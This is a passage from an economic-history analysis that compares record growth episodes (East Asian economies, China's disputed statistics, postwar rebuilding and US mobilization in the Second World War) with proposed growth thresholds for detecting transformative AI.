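These are logarithmic rates, which are slightly lower than compound annual rates, so 8.5% here is 8.9% compounded. TFP growth in the four economies was unremarkable. In the studies that Young used for comparison, TFP grew 4.1% a year in Japan in 1952–73, 3.7% in West Germany, 3.0% in France and 2.0% in Brazil.

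Earlier studies had found faster TFP growth, and Young traced part of the difference to farmland. One study put South Korea's TFP growth in 1960–73 at 4.1% a year. Land and farm inventories made up 68% of the country's capital stock in 1959, and because the amount of land didn't change, total capital appeared to grow by only 3.4% a year, while factories and equipment grew by more than 10%. Because measured capital grew so slowly, much of the growth in output was counted as TFP growth.

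In Singapore, growth in output per effective worker slowed as inputs accumulated, from 9.2% a year in the late 1960s to 2.7% in the 1970s and 0.2% in the 1980s. TFP growth was 3.9%, −1.6% and −0.7% in the same periods.

Young described the problems with his own data at length. At least 40% of the output in Singapore's index of industrial production had no correction for price changes. Taiwan's statisticians assumed that civil servants became more productive every year, while most countries assume no improvement. Using the usual assumption lowered Young's estimates of Taiwan's output growth by half a percentage point and its TFP growth from 2.4% to 1.9%. The TFP estimates were less sensitive to his guesses about each economy's initial capital stock, and doubling that stock changed them by at most 0.3 percentage points.

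Paul Krugman brought the findings to a wide audience in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), which compared the Asian economies with the Soviet Union and its allies, whose growth had once alarmed the West in the same way. The Irish Times' *Fading smiles on the faces of the tigers* gives his argument that Singapore's growth rested on "perspiration rather than inspiration". Singapore had raised the share of its people at work from 27% to 51% and investment from 11% to 47% of GDP, and it could not repeat either increase. This argument is about future growth, so it doesn't lower the growth rates already recorded, even where they came from hard work and saving.

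The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged the productivity figures with a different method. National income is what workers and owners of capital receive, so *Y* = *wL* + *rK*, where *w* is the wage and *r* is the return on capital. Writing this in growth rates and rearranging gives

output growth − labour share × labour growth − capital share × capital growth = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in *r*

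The left side is TFP growth as Young measured it. The right side uses only wages and returns, which Hsieh could take from market data without relying on the national accounts' investment figures. If technology improves, workers must earn more per hour or owners of capital must earn more per machine.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, found that the two methods agreed for South Korea and Hong Kong but not for Taiwan or Singapore. Fernald and Neiman (2011), in the published version of their paper, compare his averages with Young's later figures for roughly 1970–90:

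| | TFP growth from quantities (Young) | TFP growth from wages and returns (Hsieh) |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| South Korea | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Taiwan | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Singapore | −0.5% | 1.8% |

In Singapore the dispute is about the return on capital. In Young's estimates, the capital stock grew about 3 points a year faster than output while capital's share of income stayed at around half, so the return on each unit of capital should have fallen by about 3% a year. Hsieh looked at lending rates and company earnings and found that returns had hardly moved. He concluded that the national accounts probably contained large errors. Young replied in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs* (1998) that Hsieh had also made errors, and that correcting them left only a small gap.

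Fernald and Neiman offered a third explanation. They divided Singapore's economy into firms the government favoured, such as foreign manufacturers and state-linked companies, and all other firms. Favoured firms paid less tax and borrowed cheaply. In 1974, when market interest rates averaged 10%, the government lent to a shipbuilder at 5.5%. Hsieh's market rates therefore applied only to the unfavoured firms. The favoured firms also earned large profits that shrank over time, which lowered the measured return on capital. With both corrections, technology growth for the whole economy was slightly negative, close to Young's result. Output in the favoured sector grew by nearly 10% a year while its technology got worse.

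Economists have not settled the question for the region as a whole. Lau and Park (2015) found no common conclusion among the studies of the four economies. The dispute matters here mainly because it bears on whether a country could have grown even faster. South Korea's capital and labour together contributed 8.8 points a year, as much as Singapore's and more than Taiwan's or Hong Kong's. If it had also matched Japan's TFP growth of 4.1%, its output outside farming would have grown by 12.9 points a year, or nearly 14% compounded, which is still well below 20%. No economy has sustained both rates for a quarter of a century, and the sum is probably too high, since part of South Korea's investment was a response to better technology.

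### How far to trust China's figures

China has the longest record in the table and the official accounts that economists doubt most. Three re-estimates, each using a different method, all give a lower growth rate than the official accounts.

In *Gold into Base Metals* (2003), Young studied China's growth from 1978 to 1998. Chinese firms had to report their output at both current prices and fixed base-year prices, and the government worked out inflation from the difference. Many firms found the fixed-price figure too much trouble to calculate and reported something close to the current-price figure, so part of their price increases counted as real growth. Young replaced the firms' implied inflation rates with the government's separate price indices. This cut annual growth outside farming by 2.5 points and annual GDP growth from about 9.1% to 7.4%.

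In *Measuring China's Economic Performance* (2008), the economic historians Angus Maddison and Harry Wu estimated that China's GDP grew 7.9% a year from 1978 to 2003, compared with 9.6% in the official accounts. For much of industry, they replaced reported values with estimates based on physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and metres of cloth. They also assumed slower productivity growth in services such as health and government. Their method probably underestimates growth, because a count of television sets, for example, does not capture improvements in their quality.

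*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) estimates that China's growth from 2008 to 2016 was about 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate. Local governments collect much of the data behind GDP, and Beijing rewards local officials for meeting growth targets, so the national statistical office adjusts the local figures downwards. Using value-added tax receipts, which are harder to inflate, the paper concludes that these adjustments were about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards.

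The three corrections are similar in size by coincidence, because they apply to different years and different errors. The 2019 study also doesn't refute Young's criticism of the earlier accounts, since it tests for exaggeration by local officials and he tested the treatment of inflation.

In a pessimistic case, official figures overstated China's growth by 1.7 points in every year from 1977 to 2010. Average growth would then be 8.3% instead of 10%, and the economy would have grown about 14-fold over those 33 years instead of 23-fold. The record for GDP growth over a quarter of a century would fall less, from about 10% to about 9% a year, because China would no longer hold it. In Young's figures, GDP in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore grew by about 9% a year for 24 years.

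The correction is larger for growth per person. China's population grew by about 1.2% a year from 1978 to 2003, so Maddison and Wu's estimate implies growth of about 6.6% in GDP per capita. This is slightly below South Korea's 6.9% and Taiwan's 6.8%, so the ceiling falls from 8.2% to about 7%. Subtracting 1.7 points from the 8.2% would probably correct for the same error twice, because the 8.2% comes from an edition of the Penn World Table that is already below the official Chinese figures, which imply growth of nearly 9% per person over those 33 years.

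Singapore holds the eight-year record, so that record doesn't depend on Chinese data, although Singapore's accounts have the gaps that Young described. An error of one or two points a year hardly affects a comparison between a 10% record and a 20% threshold. The one-year figures are the least reliable, and China's official figure for 1958 shows that bad reporting can push a single year's reported growth above the threshold.

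## Rebuilding after war

Honest statistics can also show growth above 20% after a war has cut output to a fraction of its old level. Estimates in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) imply that West German output fell by 61% between 1944 and 1946 and then doubled in four years. Cotra expected the world economy to grow at about that pace after transformative AI arrived.

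### Why repairs pay so well

A bombed country may have the same output per person as a poor one, but it still has most of its people and know-how, and often most of its machines. It is missing particular parts, whereas the poor country is short of engineers, managers, suppliers and working institutions as well as machines.

Suppose a mine can produce 100 tonnes of coal a day and a steelworks can use 100, but a wrecked bridge limits the railway between them to 20. Rebuilding the bridge raises deliveries fivefold at a tiny fraction of what the mine and the steelworks cost. The same bridge might add very little in a poor country with no mine or steelworks to connect. Gains from such repairs run out once the bottlenecks are gone.

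West Germany's collapse was similar. Its industrial capital stock fell by only 15% between 1944 and 1946 and was still 16% larger than in 1936. Capital per head fell by about a third, partly because refugees were arriving. With a capital share of one third, that loss would have lowered output per head by about an eighth, but output per head fell by roughly 70%. A fall in TFP of about two thirds accounts for nearly all of the difference.

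Eichengreen and Ritschl trace this to the Allied bombing campaign, which from mid-1944 concentrated on electric power, synthetic fuel and the railways. Coal could not get from the mines to the power stations. In 1947 West German mines still produced only 52% as much as in 1938, and ships were carrying coal across the Atlantic to a region that normally had plenty.

Tamás Vonyó, an economic historian, makes the same point about Europe more widely in a column for VoxEU. Industrial fixed capital grew by 20% in Germany and 30% in Italy between 1936 and 1945, although the two countries were the main targets of strategic bombing in Europe. He told Bocconi University that West Germany "did not restart from scratch". The housing shortage was a bigger problem than damage to factories. Bombs had destroyed much of the urban housing, so millions of people were stuck in the countryside without work while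 city factories were short of labour.

Rebuilding went less well where people and skills were missing. According to Vonyó, the populations of Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union each fell by 10 to 20% between 1939 and 1950. The Holocaust, the expulsion of ethnic Germans and the flight of the middle class left many firms without owners, managers or skilled workers. He attributes Eastern Europe's slower growth mainly to weak reconstruction and modest investment, which complicates the usual view, based on comparisons with southern Europe, that communist rule explains the difference.

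A country also has to be able to close the gap. Germany did not rebound like this after the First World War. After the Second, it had a currency reform in 1948, an end to many price controls, and American aid that paid for scarce imports. Its public debt stayed below 25% of national income until the 1970s, while Britain began the postwar period with debt of 175%. Eichengreen and Ritschl doubt another popular explanation, that defeat removed the cartels and lobbies that had held the economy back. Many of the regulations of the 1930s remained in the 1950s, as did many of the people who had run big business during the war.

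### How fast the rebounds were

The table sets output in 1938 at 100. West German figures up to 1950 come from Eichengreen and Ritschl's estimates, and later ones from official growth rates. The Japanese figures come from Angus Maddison's historical series. Growth is the average annual rate since the previous row.

| Year | West Germany | Growth per year | Japan | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
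| 1944 | 124 | | 117 | |
| 1946 | 48 | −38% | 63 | −26% |
| 1948 | 64 | 15% | 79 | 11% |
| 1950 | 100 | 25% | 91 | 8% |
| 1952 | 120 | 10% | 115 | 12% |
| 1954 | 141 | 8% | 130 | 7% |
| 1956 | 170 | 10% | 152 | 8% |
| 1958 | 188 | 5% | 173 | 7% |
| 1960 | 221 | 8% | 213 | 11% |

West Germany's output returned to its 1938 level in 1950. Japan's output fell to 58% of its 1938 level in 1945 and recovered in 1951. Both countries passed their wartime peaks in 1953. Only West Germany came near an AI threshold, growing about 25% a year from 1948 to 1950. Some of that growth may be output that earlier statistics had missed, since firms hoarded goods and sold them on the black market before the currency reform.

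Some other countries grew even faster in single years. In Maddison's series, output grew by about 52% in France and 31% in Italy in 1946, both above Davidson's 30% threshold, and by 27% in Austria in 1948. In all three countries, output that year was still roughly a fifth below its 1938 level.

### Jánossy's trend line

Fast growth continued in most of Western Europe until at least about 1960. If rebuilding only restored what the war had destroyed, fast growth should have stopped around 1950. Ferenc Jánossy, a Hungarian economist, explained this in *The End of the Economic Miracle* (1969) by arguing that each country has a long-run trend line, which depends mainly on the skills of its workforce. War pushes output below the line, but the line keeps rising. Growth stays fast until output reaches the level it would have had without the war, and drops to the old rate soon afterwards.

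If output stands at a share *s* of its trend, the economy grows at rate *g* and the trend at rate *f*, the recovery lasts

*t* = ln(1 / *s*) / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *f*))

years. Suppose that West Germany was on its trend in 1938 and that the trend rose by 3% a year. By 1950 the trend would have reached 143, while output was only 100. At 8% growth the gap takes seven and a half years to close, so the recovery ends around 1958. If output in 1938 was already 15% below trend because of the First World War and the slump of the 1930s, it ends around 1961.

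This fits West Germany fairly well. Its growth slowed markedly around 1960, and Eichengreen and Ritschl find that output per head had returned to the path of 1901–13. Japan fits the predicted recovery but not the slowdown after it. Extending its growth of about 3.7% a year between 1913 and 1938 puts its return to trend in 1961, but growth per person in the 1960s was the fastest in its history. A defender of Jánossy could reply that better skills had raised Japan's trend. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if the trend can be revised after the fact.

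The date of return to trend is also sensitive to the assumed trend growth rate. Adding half a percentage point to that rate over the 47 years from 1913 to 1960 raises the final trend level by 26%, and a country growing 5 points faster than its trend needs about five more years to catch up.

### Testing the thesis

Economists have tested the idea by comparing countries. Rolf Dumke's 1990 study found that the further a country's output had fallen, the faster it grew afterwards. Peter Temin's regressions for 15 Western European countries, published in 2002, used an equation of this form:

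growth = *a* − *b* × (starting income) + *c* × (wartime fall in output) + *d* × (share of workers in farming)

Here *b* measures ordinary catch-up, *c* reconstruction, and *d* the gains from moving workers off farms. According to Eichengreen and Ritschl, Temin found that the farm share mattered but the wartime fall did not. When they re-ran his regression for the 1950s with the same data, both mattered, and the statistical evidence was stronger for the wartime fall.

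Even so, West Germany grew 1.1 points a year faster than the equation predicted. Eichengreen and Ritschl thought the usual measure of the wartime fall in output, from 1938 to 1948, understated the shock. Using the fall from 1941 to 1946 instead cut the unexplained growth to about 0.6 points, and replacing logarithmic growth rates with ordinary ones cut it to below 0.3. Countries with larger wartime falls also slowed more after 1970.

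The choice of 1941 is defensible, since output in 1944 depended on forced labour and very long hours. But with only 15 countries in the regression, adjustments can easily change the result, and the new measure was chosen with the knowledge that West Germany was the awkward case. The cross-country evidence is better at showing that reconstruction mattered than at showing how much it mattered.

Vonyó's *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008) also followed countries over time, which gives more reliable estimates. He found that reconstruction explains most of the growth of the leading Western economies in the 1950s and 1960s, and that its completion ended the boom. Labour force growth also helped a great deal. In the poorer countries on the edge of the rich world, the main cause of growth from the late 1950s was modernization, as workers and capital moved into more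 productive industries. In a separate article, Vonyó argues that Hungary's growth after 1949 was also an extended recovery, so it was bound to slow whatever the planners did.

Reconstruction can't explain the whole slowdown, however, because American productivity growth fell too, and the United States had no bomb damage to finish repairing.

### What is left for catching up

Growth accounting is another way to separate recovery from catch-up with richer countries. Eichengreen and Ritschl compare West Germany with Britain, which had historically led Europe in productivity and had suffered a much smaller shock.

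| Growth per year | West Germany, 1950–60 | Britain, 1950–60 | West Germany, 1960–73 | Britain, 1960–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 7.96% | 2.85% | 3.45% | 3.16% |
| Capital | 5.66% | 3.90% | 6.50% | 5.32% |
| TFP | 5.39% | 1.19% | 1.82% | 1.85% |

West Germany's capital stock grew faster in the second period than in the first, yet output growth fell by more than half, so investment alone can't explain the miracle. In the 1950s, West German TFP grew 4.2 percentage points a year faster than Britain's. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that workers leaving farms contributed at most 0.73 points of this, assuming farm output did not fall when they left. They attribute the remaining 3.5 points or so mostly to recovery from the collapse of 1944–46.

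Eichengreen and Ritschl's own figures leave room for catch-up to explain a larger share of the growth. German output per worker was 76% of the British level in 1938, 62% in 1950 and 96% in 1960. Returning to the 1938 ratio accounts for slightly less than half of the gain on Britain in the 1950s, measured in logarithms. The rest took West Germany closer to the British level than Germany had been in 1913 or 1929, and by 1973 it was 9% ahead. Eichengreen and Ritschl would answer that Germany had been below its potential ever since the First World War, so the prewar ratios are themselves too low. The disagreement is over whether the 1901–13 trend was still a fair guide to Germany's potential half a century later.

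*The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* (Vonyó, 2014) also points to a long recovery. It shows that West German industry expanded between 1938 and 1955 entirely by using more labour and capital. Productivity took a decade after 1945 to make up its lost ground, and the backlog then kept growth high until the boom ended.

Austria and Italy show that countries can grow at similar rates for different reasons. Maddison's output figures in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* imply that Austria grew 5.4% a year and Italy 5.6% between 1950 and 1973. In 1950, Austria's output was less than half what it would have been if the country had kept growing after 1913 at its 1870–1913 rate, while Italy's was only 15% below the same kind of trend. By 1973, Austria was still 13% below its trend, and Italy's output was almost double its trend level. Much of Austria's growth could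 therefore have been a return to trend, but most of Italy's could not. These trends exaggerate Austria's shortfall because they use total output, and Austria's population grew much more slowly after 1913 than before.

### Recoveries from civil war

Recoveries since 1960 have mostly followed civil wars. Werker judged that nine of his 33 double-digit episodes came at least partly from recovery after conflict:

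| Country | Episode | Other sources of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1968–76 | Oil |
| Republic of Congo | 1977–85 | Oil, political stability |
| Lebanon | 1989–97 | Banking, manufacturing, foreign money |
| Liberia | 1992–2004 | None listed |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1994–2004 | Foreign aid |
| Rwanda | 1994–2002 | Foreign aid, market reforms |
| Azerbaijan | 1997–2010 | Oil |
| Angola | 1999–2010 | Oil |
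| Sierra Leone | 1999–2008 | Diamonds, foreign aid |

Liberia is the clearest case, because Werker explains its growth only as recovery from a "catastrophic loss in income". Werker's test counts twelve years as fast growth even though they overlap with two civil wars, because it compares only the start and end of each span.

Azerbaijan's economy had shrunk by more than 60% by 1995, after the breakup of the Soviet Union and a war with Armenia. It had to grow 2.5-fold to return to its previous size, which takes almost ten years at 10% a year. A country in that position can meet Werker's eight-year test without becoming richer than it was before the collapse. Oil also sped up Azerbaijan's growth, so the effects of oil and recovery are difficult to separate.

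Economies can grow very fast in a single year after a war. According to World Bank data, Liberia's GDP more than doubled in 1997 and Bosnia's grew by 89% in 1996. Rwanda's GDP halved in 1994, the year of the genocide, and grew by 35% in 1995, which still left it about a third below its 1993 level.

### Defining rebounds out of a threshold

Recovery to the old level of output can produce growth at rate *g* for *n* years only if output first fell by at least a fraction 1 − (1 + *g*)<sup>−*n*</sup>.

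| Growth per year | For one year | For four years | For ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% fall | 52% fall | 84% fall |
| 30% | 23% fall | 65% fall | 93% fall |

Recovering from its 61% fall in output could have let West Germany grow by 26% a year for four years, somewhat faster than it actually grew. Recovery is much less likely to meet Besiroglu's ten-year minimum, since that would take a collapse on Liberia's scale. Since 1961, world output has not come close to falling far enough for recovery to produce even one year of such growth. Its largest annual fall was about 3%, in 2020.

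Erdil and Besiroglu deal with rebounds directly. They count growth as explosive only if it takes GWP more than 30% above its previous peak. Suppose that output falls by 40% and then grows by 30% a year:

| Year | Output | Growth on the previous year | Output as a share of the earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 60 | −40% | 60% |
| 2 | 78 | 30% | 78% |
| 3 | 101.4 | 30% | 101% |
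| 4 | 131.8 | 30% | 130% |

The economy meets a simple 30% threshold in year 2, when it is still far poorer than before the crash. Under the previous-peak rule, years 2 and 3 don't count. Year 4 is exactly at the threshold, so growth even slightly above 30% would cross it. Repairs can't explain output in year 4, which is 30% above its old peak and also above the 113 that a 3% trend would have reached.

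Applying the rule to single countries removes the largest figures, including France's 52% and Liberia's doubling. West Germany's fastest growth above its previous peak was about 12%, in 1955, and Japan's fastest up to 1960 was about 13%.

Jánossy's thesis exposes a weakness in the rule, which compares output with the old peak, because recovery can run well past that peak. If a long crisis held output at 100 for twenty years while potential grew by 3% a year, potential would reach 181. A sudden recovery could then push output above 130 in a single year without any new technology. In practice, skills and institutions would probably decay during such a crisis, so this is unlikely for the world, though less so for a small country.

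The rule also does not exclude fast growth that starts from a healthy economy. A new oil field, a war boom or an influx of workers can each take a country to a record level of output. The rule can also miss growth caused by AI, at least at first. If AI raised output by 50% in the year after a 40% crash, output would still be only 90% of its old peak, and the growth would not meet the rule until a later year.

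## Wartime mobilization in the United States and elsewhere

War can push an economy far past its old peak without borrowed technology. The largest such boom was in the United States, which had the highest GDP per capita of the great powers in 1938 and so had no richer country to copy. Its real GDP rose by 92% between 1939 and 1944, which is the strongest evidence that a frontier economy can grow at double-digit rates.

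### American growth year by year

The growth rates below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) series *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*. The defence column comes from BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, which splits each year's growth by type of spending. Subtracting defence's contribution from total growth gives the contribution of everything else. The last column comes from BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product* and covers all federal purchases, most of which were military from 1942 to 1945.

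| Year | Real GDP growth | Points from defence | Points from everything else | Federal purchases, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 1.3 | 7.5 | 6.6% |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 11.3 | 6.4 | 14.8% |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 29.4 | −10.5 | 34.2% |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 20.2 | −3.2 | 44.1% |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 6.0 | 1.9 | 44.6% |
| 1945 | −1.0% | −5.8 | 4.8 | 38.3% |
| 1946 | −11.6% | −29.8 | 18.2 | 14.1% |
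| 1947 | −1.1% | −3.8 | 2.7 | 10.3% |

Growth averaged 17.9% a year from 1940 to 1943 and 15.3% from 1940 to 1944. Growth in the best year, 1942, was about one percentage point short of Cotra's 20%. Over the four years the economy grew 1.77-fold, also short of her four-year doubling.

US wartime growth fell short of 20% by less than the estimates differ between editions of the national accounts. An edition from the mid-1990s put growth near 20% in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, while one from 1975 implies 16%, 13% and 13%. Older editions valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so the result depended on how expensive weapons were in that year compared with other goods. The current index uses the prices of neighbouring years.

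Civilian output grew alongside war output only at first. In 1941 defence supplied about two thirds of GDP growth and other spending the rest. In 1942 non-defence output shrank enough to take 10.5 percentage points off GDP growth, as the government stopped car production and restricted building.

### The other great powers

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) gives GDP for the main belligerents in a common set of prices. Its American series is older than the current official one, so it shows somewhat slower growth. Military shares are at current prices, except the Soviet share, which is at prewar prices.

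| Country | Peak GDP, 1938–45 (1938 = 100) | Fastest year | Highest military share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 187 (1944) | 16% (1941) | 42% (1943–44) |
| Britain | 127 (1943) | 10% (1940) | 55% (1943) |
| Germany | 125 (1944) | 9% (1939) | 70% (1943) |
| Japan | 117 (1942) | 9% (1939) | 76% (1944) |
| Soviet Union | 116 (1940) | 19% (1944) | 61% (1942–43) |

The countries that spent the largest share of their national income on war did not grow fastest. Britain spent 44% on the military in 1940, when the United States spent 2%, but British growth fell below 3% a year after 1941. Germany grew by 3.7% a year from 1938 to 1944. Harrison notes that in 1938 the United States had far more unused capacity than the others, which explains much of the difference. A country whose workers and factories are already in use has to take resources for war from other uses.

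Soviet growth of 19% in 1944 was a rebound. The German invasion had cut output by about a third between 1940 and 1942, and output in 1944 was still 13% below its 1940 level. The 1940 peak was partly due to territory the Soviet Union had annexed from its neighbours since 1938.

Output of a single product could grow much faster than any economy. Harrison gives these figures for combat aircraft, in thousands:

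| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 1.4 (December only) | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Soviet Union | – | 8.2 (July to December) | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |

American and German war production both roughly tripled between 1942 and 1944, growing more than 70% a year. German GDP rose only 5% over the same two years, because Germany was mostly moving workers and materials from one use to another.

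### Where the extra output came from

American unemployment in 1940 was 14.6% by the official count, or 9.5% if people in government relief jobs count as employed. By 1944 it was 1.2%. The number of unemployed fell by 4.6 to 7.5 million, depending on the definition, while the armed forces grew by 10.9 million. The difference had to come from outside the labour force. Teenagers left school early, older people came out of retirement, and women took jobs. Women held 32% of civilian jobs in 1943, according to the Survey of Current Business.

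The number of people at work or in uniform rose from about 48 million in 1940 to about 65 million in 1944, and the average week in manufacturing lengthened from 38.1 to 45.2 hours. In growth accounting with a labour share of 0.7, the larger workforce accounts for a little over a third of the rise in GDP. Longer hours would account for about another fifth if everyone's had risen as much as factory workers' did. The rest must reflect more machinery, fuller use of existing machinery, higher productivity and errors in the price data.

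The government paid for most of the new machinery. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, describe how it paid for plants, equipment and tooling and then handed them to private firms to run. Firms were reluctant to build their own, partly because they feared excess capacity after the war. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) reports that government-owned plant was equal to 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. For the whole economy, Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, reports that net government investment from 1942 to 1945 was $99.4 billion, while net private investment was −$6.2 billion because private firms were wearing out their equipment faster than they replaced it.

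Economists disagree about how much slack remained when America entered the war in December 1941. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, cites an estimate by Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn that the economy had no excess capacity left by 1941. If so, idle workers and plants can't explain growth of 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943. But unemployment was probably still several per cent in early 1942, and Field points out that barely 5% of the war's real defence spending had occurred by the attack on Pearl Harbor.

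A trend line gives a rough idea of how much of the growth came from slack. Between 1929 and 1948, both years of near-full employment, real GDP grew by 3.5% a year. Output was about 18% below a line drawn at that rate in 1940 and 27% above it in 1944. The 77% rise from 1940 to 1944 therefore compounds a 21% gain from returning to the line, 15% from four years of ordinary growth, and 27% from going above the line. The economy could not stay above the line for long, since people would not keep working wartime hours or accept wartime shortages in peacetime.

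### How the government directed production

President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 planes in May 1940. Ilzetzki recounts that two economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet it. The industry made about twice that number in 1944 alone, counting trainers and transports. Most aircraft contracts repaid a manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane, which removed much of the risk of expanding.

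Getting materials to the right factories took more than money. Losman and colleagues describe a system of ratings in which a supplier had to fill an order marked A-1a before one marked A-1b. The system broke down when high-priority orders exceeded supply. In 1943 the government began allocating copper, aluminium and special steels directly, which resolved most of the materials problems by the end of that year.

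The government also used price incentives where they cost little. Copper producers received a premium of 17 cents a pound, but only for output above a quota. In 1943 the government paid almost $25 million in premiums on about a fifth of the copper supply. Paying the higher price for all copper would have cost an extra $138 million.

### Whether the boom was real

GDP counts final goods, such as a loaf of bread, but not the intermediate goods used to make them, such as flour. Economists have argued since the war over whether a bomber is a final good or an intermediate cost of protecting the society in which people consume other things.

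Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, took the second view for peacetime. He counted consumer goods and additions to capital, and included military spending only if it added to a durable stock, such as buildings. He argued that during a war for survival, winning becomes as important a purpose as consumers' welfare. *National Product, 1939-1943* (Kuznets 1945) therefore uses a separate wartime concept of national product, which adds all war output to consumer goods and civilian investment.

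He then had to find a price for goods that had not existed before the war. No 1939 price existed for most of the weapons that factories made in 1943, and the government, as the only buyer, was not choosing among them as a shopper would. Kuznets started from the cost of the labour and capital that went into munitions, valued at 1939 rates. He then made three assumptions about how efficiently war plants used them in early 1943, compared with similar industries in 1939. National product in current dollars rose from $79.4 billion to $178.1 billion between 1939 and 1943, and his price indexes turn that into the following real growth:

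| Assumed efficiency in war production (similar industries in 1939 = 100) | Rise in prices, 1939–43 | Rise in real output, 1939–43 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 49% | 10.5% |
| 105 | 39% | 62% | 12.8% |
| 130 | 30% | 73% | 14.6% |

The current official figures imply growth of 78% over four years, or 15.5% a year. Kuznets preferred the top row, which assumes the least efficiency, because scattered evidence suggested that war plants used workers and materials lavishly. Even in that row, a frontier economy grew at a double-digit annual rate.

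His later estimates were lower. They left out the pay and upkeep of the armed forces and allowed for the overpricing of some weapons. The table compares these estimates with the official series and with a measure that removes all military spending (1939 = 100).

| Measure | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Economic Analysis, current edition | 128 | 178 | 192 | 168 |
| Kuznets, revised after the war | 122 | 133 | 136 | 151 |
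| Kuznets, peacetime concept | 122 | 118 | 122 | 147 |
| All military spending removed | 119 | 102 | 105 | 145 |

The economic historian Robert Higgs favours the last of these measures and argues that the wartime boom resulted largely from how output was measured. GDP adds goods together by price because prices normally reflect what buyers are willing to pay. From 1942 to 1945 the government set most prices, rationed many goods and banned others, so prices no longer reflected this. Price controls also hid consumer price inflation, because sellers lowered quality or sold on the black market. Adjusted using one estimate of the true price level, consumption per person fell 6% between 1941 and 1943.

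Higgs also finds the official account implausible. It implies that the economy grew at the fastest rate in its history while 16 million people went into the armed forces and inexperienced workers replaced many of them, then shrank when the experienced workers came home. He considers output far above any reasonable trend line evidence of bad accounting.

The sceptical case is strong on living standards but weaker on production, since the aircraft were actually built. Losman and colleagues reproduce several measures of physical output, which avoid the problem of munitions prices. Between 1939 and 1944 soft coal output rose by 57%, crude oil by 33%, and an index of steel production by 97%, while clothing output fell by 5%. These figures fit a large increase in production, though perhaps less than the official 92%, and confirm that little of it reached civilians.

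Fast growth also remains in the record when military spending is excluded. Output excluding military spending rose by 27% in 1946, when factories and soldiers returned to civilian work, and ended the year 21% above its 1941 peak. The fast year is then 1946 instead of a war year, and its growth now exceeds Cotra's 20% threshold. Anyone using growth as a sign of AI would have to exclude 1946 because resources were shifting from one use to another.

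### Whether the war made industry more productive

Fast growth during the war might have come partly from better methods. The usual evidence is that costs fell as factories gained experience, most famously in the shipyards that built Liberty ships, which were standardized cargo ships. The economist Robert Gordon calls the result an "economic miracle". He argues that the shipyards' experience applies to all of manufacturing and that the gains lasted because people do not forget what they have learned.

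Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, quotes this argument at length and rejects it. Alexander Field compares 1941 with 1948, two years when the economy was mostly civilian, so that he doesn't have to price munitions. Manufacturing output grew by 1.98% a year between them, labour by 1.94% and private capital by 3.90%. With weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, TFP growth is

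1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 3.90) = −0.55% a year

In his later work, Field counts government-owned factories as capital, which raises capital growth to 6.75% a year and lowers TFP growth to −1.40%. TFP growth is also negative without them, but less so. Manufacturing TFP grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and by 1.49% a year from 1949 to 1973.

Field estimates that TFP in the private economy outside farming grew 1.29% a year from 1941 to 1948. Railways, shops, wholesalers and utilities became more productive even though they had received little new equipment. Manufacturing, which had received most of the new equipment, pulled the average down.

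Field argues that what workers learned was specific to products that the country soon stopped making. A shipyard that halves the time it takes to build a Liberty ship gains little from this once orders end. Meanwhile, car makers lost several years of practice at making cars. From 1942, shortages also led firms to hoard materials and forced production lines to stop and start.

Learning can be rapid on every product while average productivity falls. Suppose a factory builds one type of bomber at a steadily falling cost, then stops, changes its machine tools and starts on a larger type that costs far more at first. Costs are falling almost all the time, but whether productivity rose overall depends on how many of the old bombers one new bomber is worth. Field notes that a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices did not rise, but if it was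 worth two, they rose by half, and a price index that missed the rise would overstate growth in output. During the war the Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices were flat.

Ethan Ilzetzki gives the best evidence for learning, using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. The records include the hours of work that went into the last plane of each model delivered in a month, so they count physical planes and don't depend on munitions prices. Earlier studies of learning had trouble separating cause from effect, because the military gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well. Ilzetzki looked at changes in demand that came from strategy. When the military wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, for example, bomber plants received more orders whether or not they were efficient. To isolate such changes, he used the national output of each broad type of plane, excluding the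 plant in question.

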